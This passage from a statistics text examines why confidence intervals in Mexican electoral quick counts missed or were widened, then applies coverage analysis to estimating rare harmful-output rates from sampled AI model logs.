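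Failing the random-sign test does not imply that anyone cheated. The test assumes that an honest error of a given size is equally likely in either direction, which cannot be true when the correct count is small. A typical station had about nine null votes, so an operator could enter 50 too many but not 50 too few. Erdely Ruiz found no clear reason for the number of null-vote errors. The limit on undercounting matters much less for Gómez, who averaged about 100 votes per station, and her surplus remains unexplained.

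He then recalculated the intervals, keeping the committee's margins but moving each centre to the estimate from the same stations' official figures. All eight of the new intervals shown in the last column of the table contain the official share, and the recalculated interval for turnout, 53.05–53.89%, contains the official turnout.

### Why Del Mazo's interval missed

More stations had a wrong figure for Del Mazo than for any other candidate, probably because of clerical errors. Four parties had nominated him jointly, and voters could mark any combination of the four, so someone had to record and add up 15 kinds of vote for him. Erdely Ruiz concludes that the errors look random, but that they lost him an average of 0.19 votes per station, which was enough to make the interval miss.

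A difference of 0.19 votes per station is too small to explain why the interval missed Del Mazo's result. According to the news site Megalópolis MX, his 33.69% amounted to 2,048,325 votes, which implies about 6.08 million votes in all, or 327 per station. With the official figures, his share in the sample is 33.38%, or about 109.2 votes per station. Subtracting 0.19 votes from both his total and the station's total lowers his share by only 0.04 points. The upper limit of his interval would then have been 33.76%, so the interval would have contained his result.

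Most of the error in Del Mazo's estimated share came from votes wrongly added to the other totals. The other average differences in the table sum to +1.83 votes per station. These extra votes increased the total by which the committee divided Del Mazo's votes, so his share fell from 109.2/327 to 109.2/328.8, a drop of 0.19 points. That alone would have put his upper limit at 33.61%, below his official result. Gómez's extra votes and the extra null votes account for 1.64 of the 1.83, and would have been enough by themselves to put the limit below his result.

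The two effects together should lower Del Mazo's share by about 0.22 points, and the centre of his interval did move by 0.21. Turnout offers a separate check. All the differences together add 1.64 votes per station, or 0.5%, which should raise the turnout estimate from 53.47% to 53.74%. The centre of the committee's interval was 53.73%. (The calculation ignores the different weights of the districts, which probably accounts for the small discrepancies.)

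The errors that moved Del Mazo's interval were therefore mostly the ones that had failed the random-sign test. The errors in his own figures were numerous but nearly cancelled out. A reviewer who looked only at those figures would have found nothing unusual and might have blamed bad luck for the interval missing the result.

Even with the official figures for these 1,347 stations, the estimate is 0.31 points below Del Mazo's true share, so sampling error accounts for more of the gap than the data errors do. Neither error alone would have made the interval miss. For null votes, sampling error was only 0.02 points, and the data errors caused almost all of the gap.

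The turnout interval is the opposite case. Its centre was within 0.01 points of the official result, but only because two errors cancelled out. The sample was about a quarter of a point too low, and the extra votes made up the difference. The interval still counts as a success in the tally of hits and misses.

### What the redraws could not have found

Comparing the published intervals with the full count tests the whole operation: the draw, the stations that never reported, the telephone calls, the formulas and the merging. A fault in any of them can cause an interval to miss the full-count result. But each election provides only one sample and a handful of related intervals, so the comparison can detect only large faults and can't identify their cause.

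Redrawing many samples from the full count makes it possible to measure coverage precisely. With 100,000 samples, the simulation can estimate a coverage near 95% to within about 0.1 percentage points. But in these samples, every selected station reports and every figure is the official one. A method can therefore pass this test perfectly and still miss on election night. No number of redraws would have revealed that the results reported by telephone included extra votes for Gómez and extra null votes.

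A redraw test can, however, detect a bad interval formula if the computer uses the election-night formula to calculate an interval from each new sample alone. The share of these intervals that contain the official result is the method's coverage under ideal conditions. Mendoza checked coverage this way on past elections when he recommended the 2024 sample size.

When Erdely Ruiz counted misses in his redraws, he gave every interval the margin he had already taken from the full count instead of calculating a new one each time, so each interval had 95% coverage by construction. This suits his purpose, which was to learn how often sound intervals miss together, but it cannot show whether the committee's own formulas produced sound intervals. If a formula ignored the clustering of votes and gave intervals a quarter of the correct length, a test that used that formula to recalculate the intervals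 in each redraw would show coverage of about 38%, while his would still show 95%.

His comparison of margins partly fills this gap, since most of the committee's margins were close to the achievable ones. But it covers only the margins from one night, and a formula's margin changes from sample to sample. A full test would apply all three of the committee's methods, and the merging, to each redrawn sample.

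The redraws also treat the 1,347 stations that reported as a random selection from each district. If people at the 471 missing stations voted differently from people at the reporting stations in the same district, the true error was larger than the redraws suggest.

### The criticism and the reply

When the district count ended on 9 June, IEEM (2017) emphasised how well the quick count agreed with it, and COTECORA called the quick count a success later that month. COTECORA's report mentions only Del Mazo's interval as a miss, although its own table also shows null votes outside their interval. The report describes the data errors as minor and neutral, based on a comparison with the preliminary tally. The later comparison with the district count contradicts "neutral" for two of the eight categories.

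In July 2017 the journalist Luis Miguel Carriedo Téllez published a column in *El Heraldo de México* under a headline that described the quick count as mortally wounded. He argued that the counts in the State of Mexico and Coahuila had both failed. The State of Mexico count had identified the correct winner, he wrote, but Del Mazo's result was above the top of the range, and in a tense election a tenth of a point could make the difference between trust and suspicion. Gabriel Corona Armenta, a former member of IEEM's governing council, later called this perhaps the best assessment of the count, and said he could not say that the count had been free of bias.

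Coahuila's quick count, held the same night, was much less accurate. INE reports that it estimated 36.6% to 39.1% for Guillermo Anaya and 34.7% to 37.3% for Miguel Riquelme. Anaya received 35.75% and Riquelme won with 38.19%, so both intervals missed by nearly a percentage point and the quick count put the candidates in the wrong order.

Erdely Ruiz replied that nobody can judge an interval only by whether it contains the result. A 95% interval misses 5% of the time even when everything works, and only a useless interval from 0% to 100% is certain to contain the result. He also objected to Carriedo's statement that the range had not been precise, because precision in statistics refers to the length of an interval, and all nine intervals were shorter than the planned one percentage point. He argued that the data errors, not a weakness in the quick count itself, explained the miss.

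His first point is correct, but the 5% allowance covers only chance in drawing the sample and assumes that the figures are right. It would not excuse a miss caused by wrong figures, and sampling error cannot reasonably explain the null votes in any case. His last point defends the sample and the formulas but not the quick count as published, because the telephone calls were part of it. Carriedo had said that the published range was wrong, and the analysis of the data errors shows why he was right.

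His evidence is much stronger on the question most people cared about, which was who came first. Another critic, Bernardo Barranco, objected to the president of IEEM's council calling the difference between first and second place significant. The president was reading out a conclusion the committee had written. In 100,000 redraws of 1,347 stations, Del Mazo's lead over Gómez averaged 2.78 points, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A sample would have to miss the average lead by more than seven standard deviations to put Gómez ahead. The chance of that is about one in nine trillion, provided the figures are correct and the reporting stations are representative.

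The errors in this count also made Del Mazo's lead look smaller. His lead was 2.04 points at the centres of the published intervals and 2.33 points in the official figures for the same stations. According to a press digest from IEEQ, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the leader of Gómez's party, rejected the quick count and said that she had won. But the errors in the quick count had favoured her. This comparison cannot test complaints against the official count, because all these tests assume that the official count is correct.

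The recalculated intervals call for some caution because a member of the committee looked for an explanation after he knew which intervals had missed. Someone in that position can try several explanations and publish the one that works. It is also weak support that all nine recalculated intervals contained the full-count result, since this would happen 63% of the time for intervals with 95% coverage and 13% of the time for intervals with 80% coverage. However, the correction left him little room for choice, because he replaced every figure from every station in the sample, including those for the seven intervals that had been right.

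The best support for his explanation dates from before the election. The committee held three rehearsals in May, in which field staff phoned in results the committee had made up. Because it knew the true shares, it could check its intervals at once. Four intervals missed the true share in the first rehearsal, three in the second and two in the third. One candidate's figures came back too high every time, by 1 to 2.9 votes per station, and another's came back too low. The committee warned of a possible bias in the incoming data and recommended that two operators enter each figure independently. Because this warning came before the election, it could not have been made up to excuse the later misses. Erdely Ruiz recommends applying his method to rehearsals as well, while there is still time to correct how the figures come in.

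## Why coverage departs from the stated confidence: dependence, missing stations and merged intervals

Wrong figures spoiled two of the State of Mexico's intervals in 2017, but coverage can fall short even when every figure is correct. A formula may wrongly treat the errors in different districts as unrelated, or the stations still missing at the end of the night may differ from those that reported. A committee can raise coverage by publishing one wide interval that includes several teams' estimates. Mexico's presidential quick counts provide examples of all three.

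### Errors shared between districts

A national estimate is a weighted average of district estimates, so its variance depends on whether the errors in different districts tend to go the same way. Erdely writes the variance of a candidate's national share as

σ² = Σ βᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ βᵢβᵣ Cov(i, r)

- βᵢ is district i's share of the country's registered voters.
- σᵢ² is the variance of the candidate's share in district i.
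- Cov(i, r) is the covariance between districts i and r, which is positive when their errors tend to have the same sign. The second sum covers every pair of districts.

If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero and the first sum is enough, since overestimates in some districts tend to offset underestimates in others. If the covariances are positive, the errors tend to go in the same direction, and a formula without the second sum gives an interval that is too narrow.

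Even a tiny correlation between districts' errors matters, because 300 districts form 44,850 pairs. Suppose all districts have the same size and variance, and the errors in any two have correlation r. The variance of the national estimate is then 1 + 299r times what it would be if the errors were independent. With r = 0.01, it is about four times as large, so the interval should be about twice as long. A nominal 95% interval that ignores the correlation would cover the true value only about 67% of the time.

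Nobody can estimate 44,850 covariances on election night. Erdely therefore calculates the standard deviation under independence, σ_ind, and the largest one possible, σ_max, which assumes that all districts err together. With 300 equal districts, σ_max is about 17 times σ_ind. He then takes a weighted average:

σ = (1 − δ)σ_ind + δσ_max

He found each candidate's weight δ by drawing 10,000 stratified samples from the same election's full count and choosing the value that made 95% of the intervals contain the known result. For the three leading candidates in 2006, 2012 and 2018, δ was between 0.15 and 0.24.

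This adjustment is one part of what Erdely calls a copula model. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one with a chosen degree of dependence. The model first gives a distribution for a candidate's share of registered voters. Dividing that share by turnout gives the candidate's share of votes cast, but the share of registered voters and turnout are related. He estimates their correlation from the sampled stations, uses the copula to simulate many pairs of values, and divides the share by turnout in each pair. The interval is the shortest range that holds 95% of the results.

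He compared this model with the Bayesian normal model of Mendoza and Nieto-Barajas in a redraw test. For each election, he drew 10,000 samples, each with as many stations as had reported on election night, and calculated intervals from each sample. The table gives the coverage of the intervals with a stated confidence of 95%. PAN and PRI are the National Action Party and the Institutional Revolutionary Party.

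| | Normal model: 2006 | 2012 | 2018 | Copula model: 2006 | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN candidate | 93.7% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| PRI candidate | 93.7% | 93.9% | 94.5% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| López Obrador | 94.0% | 92.9% | 90.1% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% |

With 10,000 samples, these percentages are accurate to about 0.4 points, so seven of the normal model's nine figures are too low for chance to be a good explanation. The worst is López Obrador's in 2018, where the intervals missed twice as often as they should have. Those intervals were 0.55 percentage points long on average and needed to be about 0.65. The copula model's intervals averaged 0.67.

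### What the adjustment really corrects

In these redraws, the computer selected each district's sample separately, so a draw that happened to favour López Obrador in one district had no effect on the draw in any other. The sampling errors were therefore independent, and the second sum in the variance formula was zero. This means the results can't support the conclusion Erdely draws from them, that quick counts must allow for dependence between districts.

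Yet the copula model needed a δ of about 0.2, which makes the interval more than four times as long as it would be under independence. The most likely reason is that the model treats votes within a district as independent and so ignores how they cluster at stations. The design effect of about 15 calculated earlier for Mexico means that an interval that ignores clustering is too short by a factor of 3.9, which is nearly the whole correction. The weight was meant to represent dependence between districts, but in these tests it mostly made up for dependence between neighbours who vote at the same station.

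The normal model allows for clustering, so something else must explain its low coverage. One possible cause is its assumption that the votes for different candidates at a station are independent. Where López Obrador does better than expected, his rivals usually do worse, and both differences raise his share of the votes cast. Assuming independence therefore understates how much his share varies. The effect is largest for a share near one half, which is consistent with the low coverage for his 53% in 2018. Erdely did not test this explanation.

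The copula model's good coverage is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he fitted δ to the same elections he used for the test. A fairer test would apply the weights from 2012 to 2018. For 300 equal districts, the published weights imply that coverage in 2018 would have been roughly 90% for the PAN candidate, 86% for the PRI candidate and 90% for López Obrador. That is no better than the coverage of the normal model, which needed no fitting to past results.

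Errors can still be correlated between districts on a real election night. A badly designed form could cause the same mistake everywhere, or rural stations could be late in most districts at once. Redraws contain no such errors, so neither model's coverage in the table allows for them.

### Stations that report too late

Mexico's committees publish their estimates late on election night, when part of the sample is always missing. Rodríguez and colleagues list six national quick counts between 2003 and 2021, in which the share of the sample received in time ranged from 67.5% in the 2018 presidential count to 95.1% in the 2006 presidential count. In 2024 the presidential count used 5,651 of 7,602 stations, or 74.3%, according to INE. The counts for state elections that year ranged from 45.2% in Chiapas to 80.6% in Guanajuato.

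The effect of missing stations depends on why they are missing. If telephone faults affect stations by chance, the data are "missing completely at random". The stations that report are still a random sample, so although the committee loses precision, a correct formula gives a longer interval with the right coverage.

Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the chance of being missing depends only on things they know about every unit. The name is misleading, since the pattern need not look random. For example, rural stations may report late, but with vote shares similar to those of rural stations that report on time. The committee knows which stations are rural, so it can give more weight to the punctual rural ones.

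The hardest case is "missing not at random", in which lateness depends on the votes themselves, even among stations that look alike. Officials and party representatives may argue for longer where the result is close. It is then impossible to tell how large the bias is from the figures that have arrived. Rodríguez and colleagues believe that lateness in Mexican quick counts depends on both the type of station and the votes, because large or rural stations report late and so do stations with disputes over the result.

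If the difference in a candidate's vote share between missing and reporting stations is known, the size of the bias is that difference multiplied by the missing share of the sample. For example, if a third of the sample is missing and a candidate does one point better there than at the reporting stations in the same districts, the estimate will be a third of a point too low on average. If the interval extends a third of a point either side of the estimate, as it roughly did for López Obrador in 2018, this bias reduces its coverage from 95% to 50%.

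A larger sample makes this worse. If the committee doubles the sample and a third is still missing, the bias stays the same while the interval shrinks by 29%, so coverage drops to about 21%.

Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a larger sample would also increase the bias. Each field worker is responsible for about four stations on average, and a larger sample means that more workers must report from several stations. The 2024 committee was less worried about workload. Its studies had found that a smaller sample does not necessarily arrive sooner. It advised INE not to cut the sample too far and warned that estimates from a severely reduced sample could be inaccurate enough to destroy the quick count's credibility. The large gaps between the presidential candidates reduced that danger in 2024.

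### Filling in the missing results

Rodríguez and colleagues developed two ways to estimate with an incomplete sample and used both for the Chamber of Deputies in 2021. One is multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values:

1. A regression predicts a party's votes at each missing station from the number of registered voters and the votes for the main parties. Since those votes are missing too, the computer starts with averages and improves the predictions party by party over five rounds.
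2. The computer finds a few reporting stations with similar predictions, picks one at random and copies its actual votes.
3. It repeats the process until it has 15 complete samples, and applies the bootstrap to each.
4. It combines the 15 results into one interval, which allows for the variance within each sample and for the differences between the 15.

The missing values are filled in 15 times because a single set would be treated as real data, which would make the interval too short. The differences between the 15 sets measure the uncertainty about the missing values.

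The other method is Bayesian and deals with districts that have sent no data. Before the election, the researchers grouped the 300 districts by their 2018 results in seven ways, ranging from one group of all 300 to 300 groups of one. On election night, the method gives a district without data the average from its smallest group in which another district has reported. It counts this average as one station with 750 voters, so the average carries little weight.

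Because this method fills each gap only once, its intervals are too short. The researchers compensate by calculating them at a higher confidence level than the 95% they report. They use 99% when less than 60% of the sample has arrived, 98% when between 60% and 70% has arrived, then 97%, 96% and finally 95% once at least 90% has arrived.

They chose these levels by testing coverage on simulated samples. Using the 2018 election, they modelled how a station's characteristics and votes affected its arrival time, removed stations from the samples according to that model, and measured how often the intervals contained the true result. They say that coverage was far below the stated level but give no percentages. The adjustments allow a rough estimate of coverage. If the intervals were correctly centred but too short, and a 99% interval was needed for 95% coverage, the ordinary 95% interval contained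 the true result about 86% of the time. If a 98% interval was needed, the figure was about 90%.

This correction is reliable only to the extent that stations report late for the same reasons as in 2018. It also lengthens the interval, which is an inefficient way to correct for a biased estimate.

In 2021 the two methods began to agree at around 8.30 p.m. and agreed fully by 10.35 p.m., when 79.4% of the sample had arrived. That agreement is weak evidence that the missing stations didn't distort the estimates, because both methods filled the gaps with figures from stations that had reported. Rodríguez and colleagues note that multiple imputation can also handle data that are missing not at random. But this requires an outside assumption about how the missing stations differ, and copying votes from similar reporting stations doesn't supply one.

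The first estimates that night, at 6.30 p.m., used data from three stations. The Bayesian intervals were suitably wide, but the imputation method gave narrow ones. There were no data on some of the ways to vote for a coalition, so the researchers had entered zeros for those votes, and these zeros did not vary between filled-in samples.

In 2024 one of the presidential teams also used a hierarchical model, which estimates all the districts together. The fewer reporting stations a district has, the more its estimate is pulled from its own data towards the average of similar districts. The model predicts the votes at every station it has no figures for and adds them to the reported votes. If the model includes station characteristics, such as whether a station is rural, it can correct for rural stations reporting late. Like imputation, it cannot correct for a difference that appears only in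 the missing votes.

### Joining several teams' intervals

The published intervals for 2018 and 2024 differ greatly in width. INE's *¿Qué es el Conteo Rápido?*, an explainer for voters, gives the 2018 intervals, and INE's *Informe que presenta la Secretaría Ejecutiva sobre el resultado de la sumatoria* (2024) gives the final shares for 2024.

| | Published interval | Length in points | Full count |
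|---|---|---|---|
| **2018** | | | |
| Andrés Manuel López Obrador | 53.0–53.8% | 0.8 | 53.19% |
| Ricardo Anaya | 22.1–22.8% | 0.7 | 22.28% |
| José Antonio Meade | 15.7–16.3% | 0.6 | 16.41% |
| Jaime Rodríguez | 5.3–5.5% | 0.2 | 5.23% |
| **2024** | | | |
| Claudia Sheinbaum | 58.3–60.7% | 2.4 | 59.76% |
| Xóchitl Gálvez | 26.6–28.6% | 2.0 | 27.45% |
| Jorge Álvarez Máynez | 9.9–10.8% | 0.9 | 10.32% |

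All these percentages are shares of all votes cast, including null votes. Changing the denominator can change whether an interval contains the final result. If null votes and votes for unregistered candidates were excluded, Sheinbaum's share would be 61.27%, which is outside her interval, and Jaime Rodríguez's would be about 5.4%, which is inside his.

Two of the four intervals in 2018 missed. Jaime Rodríguez's lower limit may have been as low as 5.25% before rounding, which would put his share only 0.02 points, or roughly 10,000 votes, below it. *Análisis de las actas de cómputo distrital de la elección presidencial*, by Mexico's electoral tribunal (TEPJF), lists inconsistencies in 95 of the 300 district tally sheets. A share this close to the limit is therefore poor evidence for or against the interval.

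The miss for Meade is more serious. In Erdely's redraws of 5,254 stations, an interval with about 95% coverage extended 0.24 points on either side of the estimate for Meade. The final share was 0.41 points from the centre of the published interval. Sampling error would produce a gap that large less than once in 300 elections, even allowing for rounding. Missing stations are a plausible cause, because almost a third of the sample had not arrived. If Meade did 1.3 points better at the missing stations than at the others in the same districts, that would be enough to explain the gap. Wrong figures could also have contributed.

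In 2024 three teams worked on the presidential count. The committee published the union of their intervals, from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit. This range contains the final share whenever at least one team's interval does, so its coverage is at least as high as any single team's.

How much higher the coverage is depends on how the teams' errors are related. Three independent 95% intervals would all miss only once in 8,000 elections. But all three teams used the same stations, so an unlucky sample or a bias from missing stations would affect all their estimates. Coverage could then be little better than that of one team.

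A merged interval can also contain the final share when no team's own interval does. Suppose two teams estimate 59.0–59.5% and 60.0–60.5%, and the published interval is 59.0–60.5%. A final share of 59.8% then counts as a hit, although it falls between the two teams' intervals.

Sampling error explains little of the length of the 2024 intervals. The committee had planned for intervals at most 0.47 points long with 7,500 stations. With the 5,651 that reported, that maximum rises to 0.54. Sheinbaum's interval was more than four times as long. The teams used the same data, so either their estimates differed substantially or at least one team's own interval was very wide.

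In 2024 the committee formed 41 intervals by union that INE compares with a completed district count. All 41 contain the final share. If each interval were cut to half its length around the same centre, only 28 would still contain it. Coverage would fall from 100% to 68%, so the union did raise coverage by widening the intervals.

Properly calibrated 95% intervals would also give almost exactly that 68% if cut to half their length, so the unions were not absurdly wide overall. A single team's intervals, if much shorter than the unions, would probably have missed far more than 5% of the time. This evidence is limited because the intervals within each race are related and the centre of a union is not necessarily any team's best estimate.

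All three presidential results would still have been inside intervals half as long. In Yucatán, however, a slightly shorter interval would have missed the winner's final share of 51.48%, which was just below the upper limit of 51.6%. But the same width also caused the overlap that kept this quick count from naming a winner.

A union of the teams' intervals is not designed to have exactly 95% coverage. Its length depends on how much the teams disagree, and adding another team can lengthen it but never shorten it. For Guanajuato and Puebla, the committee instead used the median of the teams' intervals, which limits the influence of one unusual estimate. Rodríguez and colleagues suspect that the union is not the best way to combine intervals, but they do not test an alternative.

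### The result withheld in 2006

The 2006 presidential election was so close that the length of the intervals determined whether the public heard a result that night. The Federal Electoral Institute (IFE), INE's predecessor, had agreed to announce the estimates only if the intervals of the two leading candidates were at least 0.6 points apart. Because they were not, IFE said that the quick count could not identify a winner, and published the estimates the next day. In the full count that Erdely used, Felipe Calderón beat López Obrador by 0.58 points.

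A rule like this rewards intervals that are too short. In the comparison of methods for 2006 described earlier, the two candidates' Bayesian intervals were 0.11 points apart, and their classical intervals were 0.65 points apart. The classical intervals would have satisfied the rule, although two of the three classical intervals missed the final result.

Erdely argues in *La falacia del empate técnico electoral* that a "technical tie" has no basis in probability. Each candidate's interval is calculated separately, ignoring how the candidates' shares are related, so the intervals cannot show how likely the leader is to win. In his example, one candidate's interval is 35.75–36.45% and another's is 35.06–35.76%. These overlap by 0.01 percentage points, so commentators would call a tie. If the second interval were 0.02 points lower, they would see a clear leader, although the leader's chance of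 winning would be practically the same.

He proposes that the committee publish the leading candidate's probability of victory instead. In his 10,000 redraws of the 2006 election, Calderón was ahead in 99.49% of the samples. The average probability of victory was 99.75% under the normal model and 99.70% under the copula model. On this evidence, a sample of that size was enough to identify the winner.

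His figures also show how strict IFE's rule was. They imply a standard error of about 0.23 points for Calderón's lead. With the normal model's average interval lengths, the lead had to exceed about 0.46 points for the 95% intervals not to overlap, which is close to an ordinary 95% test of the lead. IFE also required a gap of 0.6 points between the intervals, which raised the required lead to about 1.06 points, or more than four and a half standard errors. With a true lead of 0.58 points, a sample would have met this requirement only about 2% of the time.

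So the overlap of the intervals mattered less than the safety margin IFE had added. That margin was larger than sampling error required, but it makes more sense as protection against missing stations and wrong figures, which Erdely's probabilities leave out.

Missing stations posed little risk to the 2006 estimate. The centres of the Bayesian intervals put Calderón 0.72 points ahead, and only 4.9% of the sample was missing. López Obrador's margin relative to Calderón would have had to be about 15 points better at the missing stations than at the reporting ones to reverse that lead. If as much of the sample had been missing as in 2018, a difference of just over two points would have been enough.

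Wrong figures were a more realistic concern. The errors in the State of Mexico in 2017 changed the estimated lead by about 0.3 points, nearly half of Calderón's lead. In Coahuila that year, the eventual loser was 1.85 points ahead when measured from the centres of the intervals. A probability of victory calculated from that sample alone would have strongly favoured the wrong candidate, whereas the overlap between the intervals at least gave a reason to wait.

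IFE could have met Erdely's objection and stayed cautious by setting a minimum for the lead itself, including a stated allowance for non-sampling errors. With an allowance of 0.3 points added to the ordinary 95% margin of about 0.44, the minimum lead would have been 0.74. Calderón's estimated lead was 0.72, so IFE would have withheld the result that night even under this milder rule.

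## Estimating a rare harmful-output rate from sampled logs

A Mexican quick count can treat its sampling error as bell-shaped because each national estimate combines the votes at thousands of stations. A harmful-output rate may rest on ten harmful outputs, or on none. The usual interval formula then fails badly, even if the sample is perfectly random, no units are missing and the judge labels every output correctly. (The calculations below take all labels as correct. Wrong ones cause further trouble.)

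The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the harm rate in the sample and n is the number of sampled outputs. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the developer labels 1,000 outputs. The chance that none of them is harmful is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case p̂ is zero, the term under the square root is also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Samples with one to five harmful outputs all give intervals that contain 0.1%, and samples with six or more almost never occur. Coverage is therefore about 63%, although the stated confidence is 95%.

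Larger samples improve coverage, but not steadily. For a true rate of 0.5%, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives a coverage of 94.5% with a sample of 591 and 79.2% with a sample of 592. The drop occurs because harmful outputs come in whole numbers. When a sample contains exactly one, the upper limit is about 2.958/n, which is just above 0.5% for n = 591 and just below it for n = 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one, and at n = 592 their intervals no longer include the true rate.

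With a true rate of 0.1% and 10,000 labels, coverage is about 93%. The interval is entirely below the true rate in 6.7% of samples and entirely above it in only 0.7%. Most misses make the system look safer than it is, because a sample that happens to contain few harmful outputs gives both a low estimate and a short interval. Many textbooks allow the formula when the expected number of events is at least 5 or 10. According to Brown and colleagues, coverage can still fall to 87% with a minimum of 5 and to 90.5% with a minimum of 10.

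### Three better intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each possible count. If the sample contains x harmful outputs, the lower limit is the true rate at which a sample would contain x or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain x or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Whatever the true rate is, the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing it.

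The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the bell-shaped approximation but calculates the spread from each possible true rate p instead of from the sample's rate. It includes every p that is within 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) of p̂. Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This interval has some width even when the sample contains no harmful output, because at any true rate above zero, the share of harmful outputs varies from sample to sample.

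The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior distribution, which has about the same effect as having already seen half a harmful output and half a harmless one. After x harmful outputs in a sample of n, the distribution becomes Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), and the interval is the middle 95% of it.

The table applies all four formulas to the earlier example of 10 harmful outputs in a sample of 10,000. It also gives each formula's coverage when the true rate is 0.1%.

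| | Interval for 10 in 10,000 | Coverage with 1,000 labels | Coverage with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.038–0.162% | 63% | 93% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.048–0.184% | 98% | 98% |
| Wilson | 0.054–0.184% | 92% | 96% |
| Jeffreys | 0.051–0.177% | 98% | 94% |

The three better intervals run from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%, or about 500 to 1,800 harmful outputs in a log of 1,000,000. None of the formulas has exactly 95% coverage, because the counts are whole numbers.

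Statisticians disagree about which of the three intervals to use. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". Their recommendation rests partly on coverage averaged over all true rates from 0% to 100%, most of which are irrelevant to rare harm. They also report that Wilson's coverage can fall to 83.8% when the true rate is near zero. With 10,000 labels, this happens at a true rate of about 1 in 57,000. At that rate, about one sample in six contains at least one harmful output, which is enough to put Wilson's lower limit just above the true rate. Brown and colleagues remove this drop in coverage by replacing Wilson's lower limits for the smallest counts.

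*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) favours a shortened Clopper–Pearson interval when an analyst already believes the rate is close to zero. The method adjusts the limits so that coverage averages 95% over the rates the analyst considers plausible. Near zero, the resulting interval is shorter and more accurate than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval, but its coverage can be poor if the analyst's belief is wrong.

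The ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval needs about 34,000 labels to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 40% of its value, compared with 25,000 for Wilson, according to *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021). A developer that publishes the upper limit as a safety claim has good reason to collect the extra labels, because Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Wilson or Jeffreys is usually good enough for tracking a trend from month to month.

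With any of these formulas, precision depends mainly on x, the number of harmful outputs in the sample. The margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x as a fraction of the estimate, so 10 harmful outputs give a margin of about 62%, and 100 give about 20%. Finding 100 takes about 100,000 labels at a rate of 0.1% and about ten million at 0.001%.

### When the sample contains no harmful output

If none of n sampled outputs is harmful, the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at zero and ends at

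1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n

If none of 10,000 labeled outputs is harmful, the upper limit on the harmful-output rate is 0.037%. When the sample comes from a log of 1,000,000 outputs, each harmful output has a 99% chance of being left out. If the log contained 367 harmful outputs, the sample would miss all of them 2.5% of the time.

Many people instead use 3/n, called the rule of three. It replaces 2.5% with 5%, since a one-sided bound puts the whole allowance for error at the upper end. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. The article also warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect seem more common than it is. This happens because the bound depends only on the number of patients, so a trial of 300 people can't give a bound below 1%, however safe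 the drug is.

Developers should choose between the two bounds before looking at the sample. If they use 3/n when they find no harmful outputs and the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval otherwise, coverage can fall to just under 94%.

Establishing a low upper bound also takes many labels and some luck. To claim by the rule of three that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 labelled outputs with no harmful ones. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the claim would be correct, but a sample of that size would contain no harmful outputs only 22% of the time.

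Intervals from clean samples, which contain no harmful outputs, pass a coverage test too easily because they are wide relative to the true rate. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the developer labels 10,000 outputs. About 99% of samples are clean and give an interval from 0% to 0.037%. This interval contains the true rate, but its upper limit is nearly 370 times that rate, so it is not informative. Mexico's merged intervals of 2024 were also wide, which made them more likely to contain the true result. McGrath and Burke therefore judge an interval by both its coverage and its margin of error relative to the rate, and recommend a relative margin between 10% and 50%.

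### Outputs from the same conversation

All these formulas treat the sampled outputs as independent. If the developer samples whole conversations, the outputs are not independent, because a user who gets one harmful answer may ask for more. The formula for the design effect is the same as for polling stations, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of outputs per conversation and ρ is the correlation between two outputs in the same conversation.

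When harm is rare, ρ is almost exactly the probability that another output, picked at random from the same conversation as a harmful one, is also harmful. If that probability is 30% and each conversation has ten outputs, the design effect is 3.7. A sample of 10,000 outputs gives about as much precision as 2,700 independent ones, so the interval should be about 1.9 times as long as one that assumes independence.

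In an extreme case, the 1,000 harmful outputs in a log of 1,000,000 fill 100 conversations of ten outputs each. The developer draws 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations, which gives 10,000 outputs. About 37% of such samples contain no harmful conversation, and the Clopper–Pearson formula then gives an interval of 0% to 0.037%, which is below the true rate of 0.1%. Samples with two or more harmful conversations contain at least 20 harmful outputs, and their intervals are entirely above 0.1%. Only samples with exactly one harmful conversation give an interval that contains the true rate, so coverage is about 37%. The formula guarantees coverage of at least 95% only when outputs are independent.

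The Mexican polling stations had a design effect of about 15 because they were large clusters, although the votes within each were only weakly related. If each conversation has ten outputs, sampling by conversation can't produce a design effect above ten, but it can come close if harmful outputs occur in the same conversations. Grouping by user can produce a larger design effect, because one account may produce thousands of outputs.

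Published measurements of ρ for text vary widely. In counselling conversations, *GEMCo* (2026) found correlations of 0.031 to 0.040 between labelled passages, depending on the labelling scheme. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured whether language models named individuals. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Neither figure is for harmful outputs, which could well be more strongly clustered, since some users seek them out persistently.

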